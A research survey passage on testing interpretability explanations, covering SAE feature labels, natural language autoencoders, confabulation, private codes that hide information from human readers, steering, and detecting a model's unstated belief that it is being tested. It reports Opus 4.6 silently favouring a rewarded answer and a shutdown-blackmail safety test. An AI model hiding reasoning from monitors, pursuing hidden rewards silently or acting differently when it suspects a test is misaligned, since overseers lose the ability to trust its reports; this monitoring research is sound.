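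The audit sampled only the labels with the worst scores, so it can show why labels appear to fail, but not how many that appear to succeed are wrong. A bad label that resembles a bad reference label would get full marks, and nobody audited the labels with full marks. The instructions also told the judge to choose the top grade whenever it was unsure between the top two. The researchers suggest that automated scores may underestimate the explainer, but this follows only if wrongly rejected labels outweigh wrongly accepted ones.

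They also scored labels by simulation, which needs no reference label, and the result supports their view that many reference labels are poor. The trained explainer's labels had an average correlation of 0.451, and the Neuronpedia labels had 0.433. The difference is small, but an explainer that had merely copied the reference labels with many mistakes should have scored clearly below them.

The judge also needs an audit. A person compared 100 pairs of labels, choosing the better label in each pair or calling it a tie. The judge agreed on 64 pairs and chose the opposite label on 3. In most of the other pairs, one of them called a tie and the other did not. The researchers report 81% agreement, but this figure includes partial credit for near misses. A judge like this can rank explainers by their average scores, but it is too unreliable to show that any single label is wrong.

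### Separating bad features from bad labels

An explainer cannot write a good label for a feature that has no clear pattern, so the diagnosis also has to cover the SAE. Kim and colleagues designed their three stages to do this.

In their first stage, an expert examines features in pairs, because some faults can't be seen in a single feature. The expert compares the snippets for two features with similar directions and decides whether they divide a concept in a sensible place. One expert used this comparison to find the feature for words beginning with "sta" that left out "state".

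In the second stage, the expert compares a feature's snippets with labels from three explainers and decides whether the labels fit. Only features with unsatisfactory labels reach the third stage, where the expert looks for a pattern that the labels missed. The error is the explainer's if the snippets share a spelling, word ending, topic or tone that no label mentions, and the SAE's if the snippets have nothing in common.

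Scores can help with the third stage. A label that does well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably describes the topic of the snippets but not the particular tokens. Scores alone are poor at finding SAE faults, however. On a reference set of 233 features, rules based only on scores and similarity found 10% of the features with no coherent pattern, while experts found 67% to 87% in their sessions.

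The experts were less successful overall. Kim and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones in each category, then averages the categories so that rare faults count as much as common ones. The rules scored 0.36 and the three experts 0.37 to 0.41. Most of the experts' errors came from the classifier that extended their judgments to features they had not examined. The labels they assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

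Combining all three experts raised the score to 0.62, but this does not measure how well they would do on the other 16,000 features. The reference set contained only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the group never had to rely on the classifier there. One of the researchers also decided the reference answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and another person might have defined the categories differently.

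The experts disagreed most about what kind of mistake the explainer had made. The number of features with a missed spelling pattern was 70 based on one expert's session and 1,187 based on another's. The method can show that the SAE causes more failures than the explainer, but not how an engineer should rewrite the explainer's instructions.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, approach the same problem with automated measures that fail in different ways. To measure clarity, a model writes new text that fits the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activation on this text with its activation on random text. If *q* is the share of pairs in which the new text activates the feature more strongly, then

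clarity = |2*q* − 1|

A useless label gives a *q* of about one half and a clarity near zero. Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing text, which a model has sorted by whether it contains the concept in the label. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations are reserved for that concept:

purity = Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁) *p*ⱼ

Here the researchers lower an activation threshold step by step. At step *j*, *p*ⱼ is the share of snippets above the threshold that contain the concept, and *r*ⱼ is the share of concept-containing snippets that are above the threshold. The fourth measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the subject model write about the concept.

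One feature in their study was active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under your belt", but its label was just "belt". A model that writes new text from this label will produce sentences about trousers, which don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. In existing text, the snippets that strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. This combination suggests that the error came from the explainer, which found the right pattern but described it too loosely.

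Another feature's label described its main concept correctly, but purity was low because the feature was also strongly active on unrelated text. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the feature, which responds to several concepts. This attribution is less certain than the one in the belt case, since their definition allows a feature to stand for several unrelated concepts as long as the label lists them all. A more thorough explainer could therefore have raised the purity score without any change to the feature. Low purity shows that the label leaves something out, but someone has to read the snippets to find out whether the rest can be described at all, and so whether the explainer is at fault.

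They also found a cluster of SAE features with the same profile as the belt feature, which suggests that loose labels are common. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that most failures come from the SAE. The two studies used different models and SAEs, but their tests may also explain the difference. An expert who reads snippets about wins under someone's belt next to the label "belt" could easily accept the label, and so could a scorer that compares those snippets with random text. Testing the feature on new text written from the label reveals that the label is too loose.

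An SAE can also lose information before there is any feature to label. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside it. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, this error fell by about a third. The subject model was the same, so at least that part of the loss came from how they had trained the SAE. A probe that succeeds on the original activations but fails on the SAE's reconstruction would confirm a suspected loss of this kind.

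### Crossing two explainers with two scorers

A simpler way to locate a fault is to replace one component and keep the others fixed. Puri and colleagues tried six explainers on the same features with the same evaluating model. The average clarity of the labels rose from 0.39 with the smallest explainer, Llama-3.2-1B, to 0.61 with GPT-4o, and purity rose from 0.35 to 0.73. Since the features had not changed, the smallest explainer's low scores were largely due to its own errors.

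Another experiment kept the labels fixed and changed the model that decides whether a snippet contains the concept. Of the snippets that GPT-4o had rated as clear examples, Llama-3.3-70B agreed on 93%, GPT-4o mini on 79% and Llama-3.2-1B on 21%. A pipeline that used the smallest model as its scorer would make good labels look bad. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

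The same approach works for activation readers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder, then had the same monitor models use the outputs to pick the true account from several candidates. The monitors did somewhat worse with the oracle's answers, and the two outputs shared only a minority of their concepts. The activations and monitors can't explain the difference because they were the same for both. The question put to the oracle might explain it, since the oracle was trained to answer specific questions but got a single generic one.

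An investigator who changes one component at a time cannot tell whether a scorer favours a particular explainer. Kim and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.1 70B both as one of their explainers and as the only scorer. They acknowledge that it may have favoured its own labels, although they expect yes/no questions to reduce the risk. To find out, an investigator needs to test every combination of at least two explainers and two scorers on the same features and snippets, because a new draw of snippets can change the scores by itself.

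| Explainer A, scorer 1 | Explainer A, scorer 2 | Explainer B, scorer 1 | Explainer B, scorer 2 | Most likely fault | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | High | Explainer A | B writes vague labels that both scorers accept |
| Low | High | Low | High | One of the scorers | Scorer 1 may be too strict or scorer 2 too lenient |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The feature | Both explainers saw unrepresentative snippets, or both scorers are weak |
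| High | Low | Low | High | Each scorer favours one explainer | With few snippets, chance |
| High | High | High | High | None visible | Both scorers use the same cue or make the same mistake |

Real scores are rarely this clear, so it helps to calculate how much the gap between the explainers depends on the scorer:

interaction = (*A*₁ − *B*₁) − (*A*₂ − *B*₂)

where *A*₁ is explainer A's score from scorer 1, and so on. Suppose that scorer 1 gives A 0.80 and B 0.60, while scorer 2 gives them 0.70 and 0.68. The interaction is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so nearly all of A's apparent lead depends on using scorer 1. If scorer 1 and explainer A are the same model, self-preference is the obvious suspect. But scorer 1 may simply be better at recognising a real difference that scorer 2 misses.

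The investigator cannot tell from the scores which of these readings is right, or which scorer is wrong in the second row of the table. Identifying the wrong scorer requires testing the scorers on features with known labels, to see whether one is too strict and rejects correct labels or is too lenient and accepts deliberately wrong ones. When all four scores are low, the investigator can use this test to rule out weak scorers, but not to learn whether the feature under investigation has a pattern. That requires drawing new snippets and reading them, preferably before looking at either label.

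## Reconstructing activations from their explanations

When one model grades another's explanation, the grade is reliable only if the grader is. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead measures how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. But a close match shows only that the text helped the second model rebuild the activation, and text that makes false claims can still do that.

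### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both models from copies of the subject. One copy becomes the explainer, which they call the activation verbalizer. They prompt it to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, with a placeholder token marking the vector's position in the prompt. They then rescale one of the subject's activations and insert it at the placeholder, and the explainer writes the description.

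The other copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the subject's layers up to the one the activation came from, which for the Claude models was usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its input is the explanation, placed inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* the explanation and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error:

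*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so for a single activation the error equals 2 − 2 cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the original and the reconstruction. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if the cosine averages 0.9, the error is 0.2. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.6, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67.

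Training cannot start from plain copies, because the explainer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it gets one. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets that stopped at random points and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the explainer to write these lists from the subject's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

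Next, during reinforcement learning, the explainer writes explanations of new activations and earns more reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from those explanations. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

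The reconstructor receives neither the activation nor the subject's input, so if it does much better than guessing the average, the explanation must carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that explanations became more useful during training for answering questions about the subject and its input, although some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions. They acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but not as evidence of privileged information.

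### How a false explanation can earn a good score

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is sufficient to recover an activation, not whether it is true. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the subject model is trying to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only those two words. If so, the score would stay the same if the part about bad news were deleted, or replaced with a false account of the state's purpose that did not change the reconstruction.

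Šekrst and Geld divide an explanation into an identifying clause, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing clause, which describes the activation's role. An auditor mostly wants the characterizing clause, since it concerns why the subject model acted as it did. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing this clause can change the reconstruction enough to steer the subject model, but point out that the score depends on where the clause moves the reconstruction, regardless of whether the clause is true.

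This argument is sound, but it comes from idealized examples and doesn't show how often real explanations are wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a similar point and then tests it. Suppose an explainer always writes "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swaps the words back before using them. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but anyone who reads the text literally is now wrong about every cat and dog. A high reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the text.

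Monitor models tried to pick out the true account of a conversation. Denamganaï reported each monitor's gain on a scale where 0% is its score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect score. When the alternatives described other conversations, monitors that used the explanation or the reconstructor gained 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the alternatives were versions of the true account with one or two details changed, a monitor reading the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same monitor gained 92% to 100% with the transcript. The explanations helped monitors identify the conversation but were poor evidence about what had happened in it.

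The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve after reading an explanation *z* is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to *z*. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly calls it horizontal rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the smallest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation. The explainer has no incentive to report this fact, even though it is true and informative.

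### Private codes and copied text

The swapped cats and dogs are an example of a private code, a use of words that the explainer and the reconstructor share but a human reader does not. To test for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the form of their explanations but kept the meaning, by paraphrasing them, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much more when they summarized the explanations in two or three sentences or removed their contradictions, but those changes also remove information, so the larger drops are not clear evidence of a code.

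Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score in these tests is based on the cosine and differs from the FVE, although both are 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
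| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on the content words and holds up when the wording changes, so this NLA does not seem to encode hidden information in punctuation or odd phrasing.

However, these tests can miss a code made up of false statements. If an explainer writes "market" whenever the subject has read about a forest, a good French translation will use "marché", and a reconstructor that understands French may still reconstruct the original activation.

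Dingeto found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The subjects were eight-layer models trained on stories from a template, so the correct content of every explanation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94. The reconstructor was relying on the false words, since changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

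To confirm that these words formed a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this explainer's output. In the affected positions, 53% to 89% of the claims changed the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the independent one. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Codes developed in all five runs of standard training.

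Small models with a tiny vocabulary may be unusually prone to private codes. Among the larger models, Denamganaï found no sign of a code in the Qwen NLA, since a reconstructor from a different NLA did at least as well with its explanations as its own reconstructor. Gemma's own reconstructor did better with Gemma's explanations than an outside one, which suggests some private conventions. But both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, so codes cannot be the main reason for that weakness.

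An explainer could also earn a good score by copying the subject's input, because a reconstructor that reads the same text as the subject can compute much the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found whole sentences quoted in explanations. Many inputs were too long to copy in full, since an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, but a partial copy may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the input, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The comparison with Claude is loose because the models differ, but an explainer does not need any insight into the subject to reach an FVE at the lower end of Anthropic's range.

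The simplest check for copying is to count how many consecutive tokens the explanation shares with the input. The average was 2.8 in Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA and 11.2 in a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Dingeto gave the reconstructor the raw input in place of the explanation, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Part of that drop occurred because the reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than ordinary text, which weakens the result as evidence against copying. Copied text, like text inversion, is accurate but adds no information beyond the prompt.

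### How many of the claims are false

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the investigator has the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 explainer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and check them. For a text about Korean historical records, the explainer correctly identified the topic as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that the text did not mention. As in this example, claims about themes were generally more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the topic.

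False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Lek and colleagues evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and a judge found that the input contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. The explanations were still informative, since a model given only an explanation and ten candidate continuations of the text picked the right one at least 96% of the time.

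One input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two resemble the right surname, so they may have helped the reconstructor while misleading a human reader.

When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate at Anthropic stayed flat. Lek and colleagues used different subject models and judges, and they counted unsupported claims as well as false ones, which makes their rates higher and harder to interpret. For example, a judge given only the input would count the report that the user is "really" Russian as confabulation, even though it is probably accurate.

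To learn which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also explained each of the last ten tokens of a text separately. They found that claims that appeared in several explanations were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads explanations for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Repetition is a useful guide, but it would not reveal mistakes the explainer makes habitually, and the evidence for it comes only from claims about the input.

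The reconstructor can be used to check a single claim, because deleting a true claim should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Šekrst and Geld read the same result less favourably. They argue that if the score tracked truth, related and unrelated false claims should score equally badly. The observed order is what one would expect if the score tracked closeness to the topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

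Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA used a stricter version of this test. Instead of deleting a claim *c* from the explanation *z*, an editing model changed it to a false alternative and left everything else alone. The effect of the claim is

Δ(*c*) = score(*z*) − score(*z* with *c* changed)

Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% had an effect greater than 0.05, and only 4.2% had an effect greater than 0.02. An explanation could therefore get almost any of its details wrong without noticeably changing its score.

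These percentages measure how much the reconstructor relies on a claim, so they don't mean that only 2% of the claims were true. Dingeto considers them a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The results also depend on the editing model. Another model that Dingeto tried followed the instructions in only 68% of cases. Most of its other edits changed too much of the text, which made claims look about seven times as influential as they were.

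The false details seem to arise partly because much of the true detail is missing from the activation, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. After correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts from a single activation only about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general topic. The explainer was at fault for making up a name, but even a better explainer might have been unable to read the name from that activation and had to leave it out.

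### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing used 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B to test whether an NLA's explanations become more useful to an auditor as training raises its FVE. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, including the score for finding secret words in the game Taboo. Others stayed flat, and two fell even though reconstruction was still improving.

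One of the declining scores came from mental arithmetic. The subject had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and the explainer read the subject's activation just before the answer. A judge then looked for a plausible method in the explanation, such as "using Vieta's formula". The other score measured whether explanations revealed when a prose passage from between 1700 and 1920 was written.

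Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information is in the activation but contributes little to reconstructing it. As training continues, the explainer may replace this information with details that lower the reconstruction error more but are less useful to an auditor. This would explain the decline, although they did not test it directly.

The test with historical periods is also some of the better evidence that explanations are useful. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B identified the period more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the passage itself. The same was true of an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age. The explanations revealed information that the subject could not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model would need the explanations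 less.

The arithmetic test needs more caution, because a plausible method in an explanation is weak evidence that the subject used it. An explainer that recovers the problem and the answer can work out a method itself. This remains possible for the NLAs released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 sees only the problem and makes up ten explanations, the best one can reconstruct the activation as well as the real explanation does.

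Their reconstructions are also too coarse to follow a calculation. When only the price in a word problem changes, guessing the average activation across the prices gives a smaller error than the NLA does. On easy problems that Gemma answered correctly, 76% of the explanations at least hinted at relevant working, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma answered incorrectly, which is when an investigator would most want to know why, only 14% contained even a hint.

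### Training for fewer false claims

Since reconstruction does not reliably penalize false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward that does. After the usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained their NLAs for another 50 with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that compared each explanation with the input and with several sampled continuations. The judge gave an accuracy score *s* from 1 to 9, and the explainer's reward became

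reward = −(reconstruction error) + *β*(*s* − 5)/4

They set *β* so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. This made claims about the input substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that researchers had injected into the subject's activations. Scores on the other tests did not meaningfully decline.

The extra training has to be short, because when Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims from the beginning, the explainer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For an announcement of a Korean language event, the standard explainer named two universities, apparently without basis. The explainer trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting.

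A more basic limitation is that the judge can check only what is in the text. It was instructed to ignore claims about the subject's inner state, so these claims do not affect the reward. Yet they are the claims an auditor most needs to rely on, and greater accuracy about the input does not show that they have become more accurate. The judge might also penalize a correct report of the subject's false idea, such as the user's supposed Russian background, if it treated the report as an invented detail about the text.

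Lek and colleagues tried to reduce false claims without using a judge. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds varying amounts of random noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help the reconstructor remove the noise. In the earlier example with four directions, noise may make it unclear whether the original activation pointed right or up. The word "horizontal" now rules out up, so the explainer earns a reward for using it. The table shows the share of claims that the input contradicted or did not support.

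| Subject | NLA released by Anthropic | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as informative as those from standard training, but most of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the improvement.

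Dingeto argues for changing the subject model instead. The proposed method, RECAP, adds small classifiers during training to keep chosen facts readable in the model's activations. In the artificial stories, new explainers then reported those facts correctly and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the share of the explainer's words that were correct rose from 6% to 44%.

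Developers would have to plan for this, because the method protects only the facts they choose and most of the benefit disappears within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. It also cannot help an investigator who has to explain an existing model as it is. Even where the method works, it shows only that the subject's activation contains a fact. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the subject's behaviour hardly changed.

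## Testing explanations by changing the subject or its input

A subject model can contain a fact without using it, so an explanation of what the subject uses is a stronger claim than an explanation of what it contains. Researchers can test the stronger claim by changing the subject or its input and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if a feature makes the subject write about war, amplifying the feature should produce more writing about war. If it doesn't, either the explanation is wrong or the intervention didn't change what it was meant to change. A good control helps researchers distinguish between the two.

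### What activates a unit and what the unit causes

If GPT-4 labels a neuron "years", the label could mean that the neuron is active when the text mentions a year. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this reading on 300 labels that GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or more. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and the label fitted 50% of the examples on which the neuron was active. As with the label "the word 'stop'", the original scores could miss such errors because random passages rarely show that a label is too broad.

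The label could also mean that the subject uses the neuron when it works with years. To test this, the researchers use a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", which the subject should continue with 2024. They run the subject on "The year after 2000 is", copy the neuron's activation, and insert it while the subject processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the subject should now answer 2001. In symbols, for any two prompts *b* and *s*,

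output(*b*, with *a* set to *a*(*s*)) = output(*s*)

where *a*(*s*) is the neuron's activation on prompt *s*. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

No single neuron changed the output on any task, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons. The tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. Groups chosen by GPT-4's confidence in their labels did about as well as random groups on most tasks, and better only for numbers. Groups chosen because their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect.

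This last comparison shows that the intervention worked and that neurons with the right effect existed, which suggests that the labels caused the failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers measured the match on the test inputs. They also tried only two tasks per concept, and a neuron that doesn't affect one task may affect another.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found the same gap in SAE features. One feature was active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the subject write about war. These facts are consistent because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that sees only the activating snippets would write "business competition". That label describes the input accurately but would mislead anyone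 using the feature to change the subject's behaviour.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against the subject's outputs. They amplified a feature while the subject continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge received the label and the three sets of text and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using labels written from activating snippets, and 56.5% of the time using labels written from the words that the feature's direction favours. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

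The gap between input and output probably depends on the layer. In two Gemma-2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features in early layers tend to respond to recognisable inputs, while features with a clear effect on the output appear mostly in later layers. Some researchers now routinely report both input and output scores, as *SAEExplainer* (2026) does.

### Editing an explanation to steer the subject

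Swapping activations requires a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way, and such prompts can be hard to write. An NLA avoids this because its reconstructor turns any text into an activation. A researcher can edit the explanation, reconstruct an activation from each version, and use the difference between the two to steer the subject model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a rabbit and a carrot. Claude Opus 4.6 had the first line, which ends "had to grab it", and usually ended the second with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation *z*, and computed

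Δ = *R*(*z* edited) − *R*(*z*)

where *R* is the reconstructor. They then added this direction to the subject's activation *h* at the line break:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit's strength, *α*, was 0.5 or more, the subject stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

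A stricter version replaces the subject's whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited explanation. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", as long as the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The failure on Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence against the explanation. The plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

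In another experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's explanations indicated that the model knew about the reward and was considering both odd and even answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token, the closing bracket of the code. They averaged the resulting directions over five explanations and added the average at that token only. The subject then gave odd numbers much more often than it had without the edit, and more often than when they added a random vector. It still always answered with a number, so the edit had not simply disrupted it.

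This result may be fragile. The share of even answers depends heavily on the size of the reward in the prompt and on small numerical details of how the model runs. The effect of the reward also does not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

### What a successful edit shows

A steering vector can work even if much of the original explanation was false. The explanation of the couplet also contained the invented line about a white jacket. Both versions included that line, so most of its contribution cancels when the researchers subtract one reconstruction from the other, and the experiment tests only the words they changed.

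Even for those words, success depends at least as much on the reconstructor as on the explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite HyperSteer, an earlier system that produces steering vectors from written instructions without explaining activations. A reconstructor that has learned how the subject represents mice and rabbits could likewise turn those words into a steering vector. One check would be to insert "rabbit" into the explanation of an unrelated activation, change it to "mouse" and steer with the difference. If that worked equally well, the original edit would still show that the activation at the line break influences a rhyme several words later, but not that the explainer had described the plan correctly.

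The mouse edit has another weakness, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The new text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make that word more likely. The penalty edit is better evidence, because it changes the part of the explanation about even numbers and the subject responds with odd ones. Šekrst and Geld give an older experiment as a template for this kind of test. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin", and researchers at Anthropic thought that it had first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the subject answered "Sacramento", a word that was not part of the intervention.

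Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading of the penalty edit. Adding the vector may have the same effect as telling the subject in the prompt that even numbers incur a penalty, which it would respond to whatever it had believed before. They conclude that the activation is causally connected to the choice but could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers.

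There is also a mathematical reason why successful steering does not single out one description. For small changes, adding a vector *v* to the activation changes the subject's output scores by about *αJv*, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If some other vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect on the output, although they are different directions and might deserve different descriptions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and test it on two open models with vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular direction to each vector made little difference to the traits in the output.

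The most striking example is a pair of sentiment vectors that pointed in nearly opposite directions but had almost the same effect on Llama-3.1-8B. It is less convincing than the mathematics because, by the same approximation, opposite vectors should have opposite effects. The most likely explanation for the match is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

Better controls would narrow down what a successful edit means. A random vector tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, but it is an easy control to beat because most random directions have little effect on a model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a direction that the same procedure produces from shuffled labels, along with a vector matched for size and for the typical spread of activations. It also checks how large each change actually was. An equivalent control for the penalty edit would replace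 "reward" with a neutral word in the same explanations. If "even numbers are mentioned" produced as many odd answers as "even numbers are penalized", the edit would only have removed the subject's information about the reward, and the vector's apparent meaning would be wrong.

### A belief that nobody can observe

These experiments have a visible outcome, such as a rhyme or a number, but a subject's suspicion that it is being tested may not have one. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. The NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

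Nobody can look up whether the subject believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely. They then checked whether the share of transcripts whose explanations showed signs of the belief moved in the same direction.

The first check compared 16 evaluations with a control set of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The measure flagged 2 of the control transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the subject never mentioned a test in its output.

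Next, they steered the subject with vectors made from the difference between a prompt stating that the subject was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

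The controls are a better check on the grader than its 97% agreement with people on 186 explanations. That figure is too coarse because the measure flags a transcript if any one of its 50 explanations shows awareness. The 4% rate among the controls suggests that the grader wrongly flags fewer than one explanation in a thousand on transcripts of that kind. But with only 50 controls, the true rate for transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

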